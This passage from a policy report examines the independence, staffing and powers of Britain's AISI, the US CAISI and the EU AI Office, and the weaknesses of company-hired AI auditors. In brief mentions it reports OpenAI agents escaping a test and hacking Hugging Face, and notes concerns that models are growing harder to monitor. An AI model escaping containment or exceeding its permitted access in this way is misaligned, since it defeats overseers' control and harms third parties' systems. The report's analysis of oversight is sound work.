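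A legal right of access would strengthen AISI's position, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a company that wanted British customers could not simply refuse. But a company that faced a conflicting request from the White House might delay its British release, and the law would not cover a model that the company used only in its own American offices.

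### No law and a new department

The government once planned to go further. According to a 2025 briefing by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the Labour minister Peter Kyle had said the party would make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and the government had promised to give AISI a basis in law. ControlAI wants AISI to become a regulator, so it had a reason to interpret the promise broadly.

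The law never came, and at the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026 Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that could surpass or escape human control), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought the copyright claim was overstated, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued. Narayan's argument also doesn't address AISI's need for access to models that companies build abroad.

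Pressure for a law is growing. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban would not by itself give AISI more access. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan the narrower question of whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

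AISI's place in government has also changed. DSIT published its annual report in July 2026, but by early September the government had abolished the department. The AI minister then worked for both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT. Reorganising a department need not affect AISI's tests. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, which may have increased AISI's influence. But no Act of Parliament sets out AISI's duties, so a less interested prime minister could shrink it or give it other work without asking Parliament.

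AISI's relationship with Parliament has been uneven. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee he chairs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date during the parliamentary recess. The delay may have been due to a busy summer and a change of department, and it is not evidence that AISI had something to hide. But a law that gave AISI more independence should also require its director to appear before a committee regularly.

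### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the risks of using AI to develop more capable AI. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the government published it that afternoon. In the passages quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors say that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. They warn that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stress that they are highly uncertain.

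Burnham responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. Independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He called the principles the start of a conversation, so they do not yet give AISI any new power.

The letter is good evidence that AISI can get technical advice to the top of government quickly. Burnham quoted it within a day, and the public could read the advice. Toral found the same kind of useful political connection in Brazilian schools.

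The public warning is weaker evidence that AISI is independent. Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda when it chaired the G20 in 2027, so a warning from his own experts supported what he already wanted to do. He also told the committee that some people in the AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for governments to step in. A finding that ministers did not want would be a harder test of AISI's independence, and no law currently requires them to publish one.

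## How have political decisions affected the US AI testing centre?

The US AI testing centre has had no permanent director since July 2026. It publishes less about its tests than it used to, and the White House now controls it more closely. These changes cast doubt on its independence, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. The centre is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year.

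### A new body with new staff

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction. It was little more than a year old when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day, the Office of Personnel Management sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing employees still on probation.

US civil servants serve a probation period when an agency hires them, and sometimes when they change agencies or become managers. They are much easier to dismiss during this period. Only part of an old agency's staff is on probation at any one time, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) points out that virtually everyone at the institute was. The memo could therefore have ended the institute.

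The institute survived, and the personnel office later added a paragraph to its memo saying it was not directing agencies to fire anyone. The memo was part of a cost-cutting drive and did not single out AI testing. But any new US overseer would also be unable to protect its experts until their probation ended, even if it chose every one of them in a fair competition.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. The centre continued to test models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Many people had expected it to stop working on safety and help speed up AI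 instead. An elected government is entitled to change an agency's mission, and this change seems to have affected the centre's daily work less than one might expect from its new name.

### Four days in April

In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns was out within days, and accounts of what happened differ.

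Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes Washington Post sources who said that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had then declared the company a "supply chain risk".

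The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

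Both accounts of the timing could be true, because people are usually still in onboarding during their first week. The Daily Signal originally reported that Burns would leave the centre, but later corrected its story. The accounts disagree about who made the decision and why. The Commerce Department's account gives no reason, while the Post's relies on anonymous sources for the reason it gives, and later reports that repeat it are not independent confirmation.

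According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile listed the job, so the Commerce Department almost certainly knew about it. Most likely, the department accepted his background and the White House objected to it.

If the Post's sources are right, officials objected to Burns because his former employer, Anthropic, had quarrelled with the government, which is close to patronage. It was fair to ask whether a director who had just left Anthropic might favour the company or still own its shares. But neither account mentions a financial conflict, and a government can require a director to sell shares, as Britain did with AISI's chair.

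Burns's replacement, Fall, was well qualified. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A fair comparison might have favoured Fall's experience of running government science over Burns's more recent work at AI companies, but it should have been made before Burns started.

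The episode probably also made recruitment harder. An Anthropic researcher thinking of joining the centre now has to consider that the White House may object to the company, however well the researcher interviews.

Fall resigned on or shortly before 20 July, after about three months in the job. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) gives no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, which leaves less time to supervise tests or defend an unwelcome finding.

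### What the centre stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. It called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter that under the order, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, would develop a classified way to measure models' cyber skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

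A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, the instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

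The centre has continued to publish some research, so a later Associated Press report that it had stopped was overstated. On 17 July, it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model of this kind at its release, and found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with. Six days later, the centre and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. NIST has since added a page on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and guidance on uplift studies and on preparing for incidents.

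The main gap is in reports on American models. In NIST's list of the centre's evaluations, every model named since the 2025 renaming is Chinese, and the latest pre-release test dates from before the renaming. The centre was already publishing very little about American models, so the pause removed little information about them.

An incident in June showed why the centre's published test reports matter. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their cyber capabilities, and the company took down two of them, Fable and Mythos. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's publications list has no report on this test, so the public heard the government's view of the safeguards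 from Anthropic and could not check whether the researchers had expressed any doubts.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

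A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the same two men to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, the month Burns left. If the official is right, the October plan extended an existing arrangement, which might also explain why Cairncross was involved in pausing the centre's reports in June.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relied on two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

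CAISI had little formal independence to lose, since it already answered to the Commerce Secretary. The informal arrangement matters because it makes political direction harder to see. Unlike a formal transfer, an informal request may leave no document for Congress to examine.

It may also be unclear whose instructions the staff should follow, which fits Fukuyama's warning about agencies that receive conflicting orders. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Cairncross was disputing the government's response to AI with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and allies in the White House thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A senior adviser to Cairncross was about to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. In October, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National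 Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

### Has anyone altered a finding?

ABC News reported that some critics worry the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No evaluator has publicly complained of this, and no draft that differs from the published version has become public.

The closest thing to evidence of political influence concerns Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in these models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 fit his complaint, because they cover the model's abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship.

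The result is missing rather than altered. The centre may have dropped these tests to save time, or run them and kept the results private. The omission also doesn't fit the fear that officials are protecting American companies, because those companies would benefit from a report that a Chinese rival's model spreads propaganda.

Selective publication can still mislead people, even if every published figure is correct.

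**Example – six good reports (invented figures)**

A testing centre examines ten American models and finds weak safeguards in four of them. It publishes its reports on the other six.

A reader would conclude that all the American models the centre tested have strong safeguards, even though nobody has changed a result. If the centre had published nothing, the reader would know less but would not have been misled.

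As a simple protection, the centre could publish the name of every model it tests and the date of the test, even if the results are secret. Readers would then know how many reports were missing. Joint tests also help, because a partner with its own copy of the data could object if someone changed the figures. This makes the Kimi K3 report more trustworthy, though AISI would have less to compare if the White House again asked companies to withhold new American models from it.

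### The case for closer control

Supporters of the new arrangement say that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, given how quickly AISI's letter reached the British prime minister, but there is no sign so far that CAISI's closer ties have increased its budget.

Secrecy is also justified in some cases. NIST (2026) says that developers frequently give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings. Publishing every detail of these tests could help an attacker and might make developers stop providing such models.

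But a report can be useful without those details. The Kimi K3 assessment includes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, with some safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. Readers can judge from these figures how dangerous the models could be without learning how to carry out the attack. The centre published them about six weeks after the reported pause, so the administration evidently did not consider all such results too sensitive to release.

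Elected officials also have a reasonable claim to choose a director they trust. Voters gave the authority to set policy to the president, not the centre's researchers, and the Supreme Court's June ruling on dismissals supports the same principle. This is a fair argument for letting the White House choose between Burns and Fall, but a weaker one for choosing so late, and it does not justify changing a test result.

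Closer control would be easier to defend if the government had clear aims and enough experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and susceptibility to outside interests have undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. Critics and supporters of the testing centre could test this claim if the centre published more of its work.

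### Congress, OpenAI and the budget

Members of both parties objected to the changes. In June, Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much of its research as possible. Budd supported the administration's security aims, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its reports.

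In August, Khanna told Lutnick that the centre had been unable to keep the stable leadership it needed. The same month, Democratic senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models requires a law. They asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

OpenAI had called for a stronger centre in early June, about a week before the news of the pause, and also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Companies rarely ask for better-funded inspectors, so this suggests that OpenAI finds the tests useful. It may also prefer a federal body that cannot block a model over a regulator that can.

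The centre had support from Republicans, Democrats and a leading AI company. Carpenter thinks such broad support protects an agency, but it did not prevent the pause. One reason may be that the agencies Carpenter studied spent many years building their reputations, while the centre was less than three years old and had much less work to show the public.

CAISI also has very little money. According to ABC News, its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million, or £60 million. A reliable current headcount for CAISI is hard to find, but the budget gives a rough upper limit. If CAISI spent it all on salaries, it could employ about 50 people at the top of its advertised pay range ($197,200) or about 80 at the bottom ($121,785). It also has to pay for benefits and computing, so the true limit is lower unless other agencies lend it staff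 or money. Even 80 people would be fewer than AISI's technical staff alone.

Some members of Congress want to spend much more on the centre. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million for it. In late June, lawmakers tried to add some of the extra funding to another bill, but a procedural rule stopped them from formally proposing it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If a bill authorised the money, Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law.

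Obernolte also wants the law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, MeriTalk reports. This would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but would not by itself stop officials from removing its director or withholding its reports. Congress could also require the government to publish a short summary of each test, with sensitive details in a classified annex, and to tell Congress within a few days why a director has left.

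## Does the EU AI Office have the staff to enforce the AI Act?

The EU AI Office has enough staff to question AI companies and read their replies, but probably too few to check many of them with its own tests. About 40 people work in its safety unit, which deals with the most capable models. Unlike AISI and the US testing centre, the Office can compel companies to cooperate, so it is the best test so far of how much a regulator can do with legal powers but few experts.

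### Powers in force since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All developers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk", must also deal with dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

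Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the Office can increase the pressure on a company:

1. It can demand technical documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give them access, which can include the source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.
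4. The Commission can impose a fine. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion.

Before the second or third step, the Office can hold talks with the company. If the company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the case. This saves staff time, but somebody still has to judge whether the promised change would work.

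The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A tip from an insider could save a small team weeks of investigation.

The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

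Companies also set many of the standards themselves. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code leaves them too much freedom to decide what to disclose and how to justify it. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in OpenAI's tests for dangerous skills, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score for a similar model.

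Martino Lena concludes that extra experts would still grade companies against the companies' own standards. She is right that hiring more engineers cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, but an engineer is more likely than a lawyer to notice that a rule for counting refusals has changed the result.

### Why the staffing figures differ

Reports of the Office's size range from 36 people to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, gave the higher figure in a parliamentary reply some months before the new powers took effect. It covers the whole Office, which also promotes innovation and robotics. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen counted over 40 of these people in the safety unit.

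In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the safety unit had 36 people. Politis reported a combined 71 people in this unit and the one for regulation and compliance, which would leave 35 for the second unit. By September, the New York Times was reporting about 40 people in the safety unit. Both counts put the unit at around 40 people, and the difference may be due to staff leaving and joining, or to one count including people on loan.

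ABC News reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people, while Politis reported that about 40 more contract posts should become available in 2027. These are probably the same posts, and the new staff may not have started work by the time enforcement began.

Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. In a unit of 40, that could be as few as 21 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

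The Office has also grown more slowly than the Commission planned. It was supposed to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 that December, about 30 of them working on the AI Act. In September 2025, more than a year after it began work, the Office had slightly more than 125 staff, still fewer than planned for its start.

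Meanwhile, a 2026 amendment expanded the Office's job, putting it in charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. In November 2025, the Commission planned to hire 53 people for the extra work and for a testing scheme (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). It has since advertised roughly 40 contract posts, though it may be filling others in different ways.

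### How the Commission hires

The Commission normally chooses permanent officials through open competitions, which place successful candidates on a reserve list that departments recruit from. This is merit hiring, but it suits candidates who can wait for a job. The Office has relied heavily on temporary posts for its specialists, and recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in March and July 2024, according to Transformer. Even this hiring took several months.

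Only EU citizens can apply, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted there was a fixed rule and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. The EU's staff rules call for recruiting on the broadest possible geographical basis but forbid reserving a post for one nationality.

A preference for balance among nationalities does little harm when the Commission is choosing among hundreds of lawyers, but it does much more if only three people with a rare skill apply and two come from a country that already has many staff in the Office. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, described the pool of European AI talent as very small. Many of these experts move to the United States for higher pay, or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

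The Office has still attracted some strong candidates. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Others came from Google and AISI.

The Office had more trouble filling senior posts. The safety unit still had no head in September 2025, more than a year after the Office opened. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps the Office test models, closed in December 2024. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, by the end of July 2026, about 19 months later. During that time, the Office helped to prepare the Code of Practice and its plans for enforcement without a lead scientific adviser.

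The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* mentioned a suspicion that the Commission's internal rules prevented it from hiring an outside scientist for such roles. Abate's appointment shows that an outsider could get the job, but it doesn't explain why the search took so long.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the Office, found in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

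Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv, which reported them in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

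The Commission did not name the companies. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

How much work would it take to read the replies properly?

**Example – reading and testing (invented figures)**

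Suppose 30 companies reply about copyright and five about safety. If each copyright reply takes 30 hours to read and check, the copyright replies take 900 hours in total.

Each safety reply is 400 pages long. Two specialists each read all of it at 10 pages an hour, which takes 80 hours in total. Together they then spend another 120 hours comparing it with published test results and writing further questions. At 200 hours per reply, the five replies take 1,000 hours.

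The total is 1,900 hours. If each of the 71 employees in the two enforcement units works 140 hours a month, that is about a fifth of their combined 9,940 hours for one month.

Suppose the Office wants to test all five companies' models, and each evaluation needs eight specialists for six weeks. With 20 specialists, it can run only two evaluations at a time. The five evaluations take three rounds, or 18 weeks.

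The Office could manage even if the replies took twice as long to read. Testing is much harder, because the same specialists also handle incidents, complaints and new models. A company could easily release its next model before the Office had finished testing the last one.

The Office did not ask every developer of an advanced model about safety. Virkkunen said it had already been in close contact with some of them. Asking only some developers saved time, but it left the Office without formal answers to the same questions from everyone. Before enforcement began, Christoph had suggested sending requests to every company that signed the Code, which would have made the companies easier to compare.

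The Office followed up in November, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A team without technical staff would probably not have thought to ask about monitoring.

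The same month, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and use evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. For example, if a company reports how much computing power it used to train a model, the Office needs a way to check the figure.

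### The call for 160 staff

Pour Demain, one of these groups, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Neither AI Founders nor Christoph, who also reports the figure, shows a calculation for it, so the figure is better treated as a rough estimate than as a measured need.

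Voss's earlier call for more than 200 staff was based partly on a comparison with Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI). In December 2024, he said AISI had more than 150 staff, five times as many as were then working on the AI Act in Brussels. The comparison shows that the Office was small, but AISI's total included managers and policy officials, and AISI has no rules to enforce, so its size doesn't show how many staff the Office needs.

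If the figure of 160 covers both enforcement units, the Office needs slightly more than twice its July 2026 staff. The 40 new posts would bring the two units to about 111 people in 2027. They would then need 49 more by 2030, or about 16 a year, plus replacements for anyone who left. If the figure covers only the safety unit, that unit would have to more than quadruple.

In the example, if half of the 160 staff were technical specialists, five teams of eight could test all five models at the same time, leaving 40 specialists for other work. Hiring 160 lawyers would not shorten the tests. A target for the number of people who can test a model would therefore be more useful than a target for total staff.

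AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Relying on complaints could work for missing copyright summaries, which anyone can notice, but it would work less well for a weakness that only the developer knows about.

### The scientific panel

The Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The experts began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

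The panel advises on how to classify and test models. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model. The Office can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. But the Office decides whether to act on an alert, and the panel cannot give companies orders or fine them.

The sixty panel members have other jobs, so comparing their number with the safety unit's headcount overstates their capacity. If each gave the Office two days a month, together they would provide 120 days a month, about as much as six full-time employees. They are likely to be most useful for judging a difficult result or suggesting a better test. Permanent staff would still have to arrange access, run the tests and write a decision that could withstand a court challenge.

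The panel could also help protect the Office from political pressure. Its members do not work for the Commission, so a commissioner cannot reassign them to stop them from raising a concern. The protection would be stronger if the Commission had to publish each alert, with any dangerous details removed, and explain any decision not to act on it.

### Protection from trade and industrial policy

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), and placed it in the department responsible for digital policy. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen oversees both the enforcement of the AI Act and efforts to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

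This creates two possible conflicts. The EU wants its own AI companies to grow, so officials may hesitate to be strict with European developers. It also wants to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. President Trump has objected to large EU fines on American technology companies. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar problem when it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

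The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Permanent officials are hard to dismiss, but contract staff are less secure because they may need the Commission to renew their contracts. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which discourages the Commission from punishing an American company just to help a European rival. But the courts offer much less protection if the Commission quietly decides not to open a case, because there may be no decision to challenge.

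There is no public evidence that the Commission has dropped a case against an AI developer for trade reasons. It sent its first requests within weeks, and in November it sent questions to two of the most important American companies. But the New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and Voss has criticised the pace of enforcement. The first large fine, or a decision not to impose one, would be a better test of the Office's independence.

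The Centre for Future Generations questions whether innovation, safety and regulation belong in one organisation. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would make its independence clearer. But the agency would probably take years to set up and would need the same scarce experts. A quicker change would be to let the safety unit publish its technical findings before commissioners decide what to do about them.

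### National authorities

National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the Act is more explicit about their staff than about the Office's. Article 70 requires each country to give them "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available". Together, these staff must have a deep understanding of AI, data, cyber security, fundamental rights and safety risks. Countries must review the authorities' needs every year. The Act sets no minimum headcount or salary and no method for testing candidates, so a government could claim to comply with a team of almost any size.

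The deadline for EU countries to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact was 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. It is hard to recruit specialists for an authority that the government has not yet chosen, although these figures reveal little about staff quality, since a country can name an authority that employs no engineers.

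Countries also had to prepare regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. Ahern (2025) warned in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that building the capacity to run them would be a considerable challenge. About 70% of EU countries had already run sandboxes for financial technology, but an official who has supervised a payment app may not know how to test an AI system that screens job applicants or assesses patients.

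The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives national authorities time to hire, but they will compete with the AI Office for many of the same people.

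## Can auditors, advisers or temporary recruits replace permanent experts?

Auditors, outside evaluators and temporary recruits can do much of the work of AI oversight, but a government still needs some permanent experts to set their tasks and judge their results. Outsiders are often better than officials at testing models, and a government does not have to pay them all year round. But the company they examine often chooses them or controls what they see.

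### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological threats.
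2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to each form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

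Each company chooses its own auditor and will presumably pay them, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The auditor reports to the company's board, not to a government agency. An auditor could also start work before the company has written the standards for its controls.

There is a further problem with asking whether controls are "operating as intended", which is that the company decides what it intends.

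**Example – a control that works as intended (invented figures)**

A company's rules require staff to review 1% of its model's conversations about computer security. An auditor finds that staff reviewed 1,000 of 100,000 such conversations last month, so the company passes.

Fifty of the 100,000 conversations helped someone plan an attack. If staff reviewed a random sample, they probably saw one or none of the 50. The auditor correctly answered the question in the contract, but the control is too weak.

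Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a narrow part of a system, or could assess controls it helped design. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and have other experts review their work. Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that, without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

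Auditors can misreport when the companies they check hire them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

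The experiment is good evidence that private auditors can do honest work if the company they audit does not choose or pay them. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

### Licensed verification bodies

A government could reduce the conflict by licensing the auditors. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to pursue them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete on cost and quality. As introduced in 2025, a similar California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence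 if sued over harm the model caused.

Licensed bodies could probably pay their staff more than a government can, and could change their methods without waiting for a new law. A government could also revoke the licence of a body that did poor work, which would give it more control than the White House accord does.

But companies would still choose and pay the body that tests them, so they might prefer the most lenient one on the list. The government would have to detect this and act, for example by repeating a sample of each body's tests. It would need fewer experts than if it ran every test itself, but they would have to be able to find mistakes in other experts' work. The legal defence in the California bill makes these checks more important, because an undeserved certificate could make it harder for a victim to win compensation.

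### METR and Anthropic

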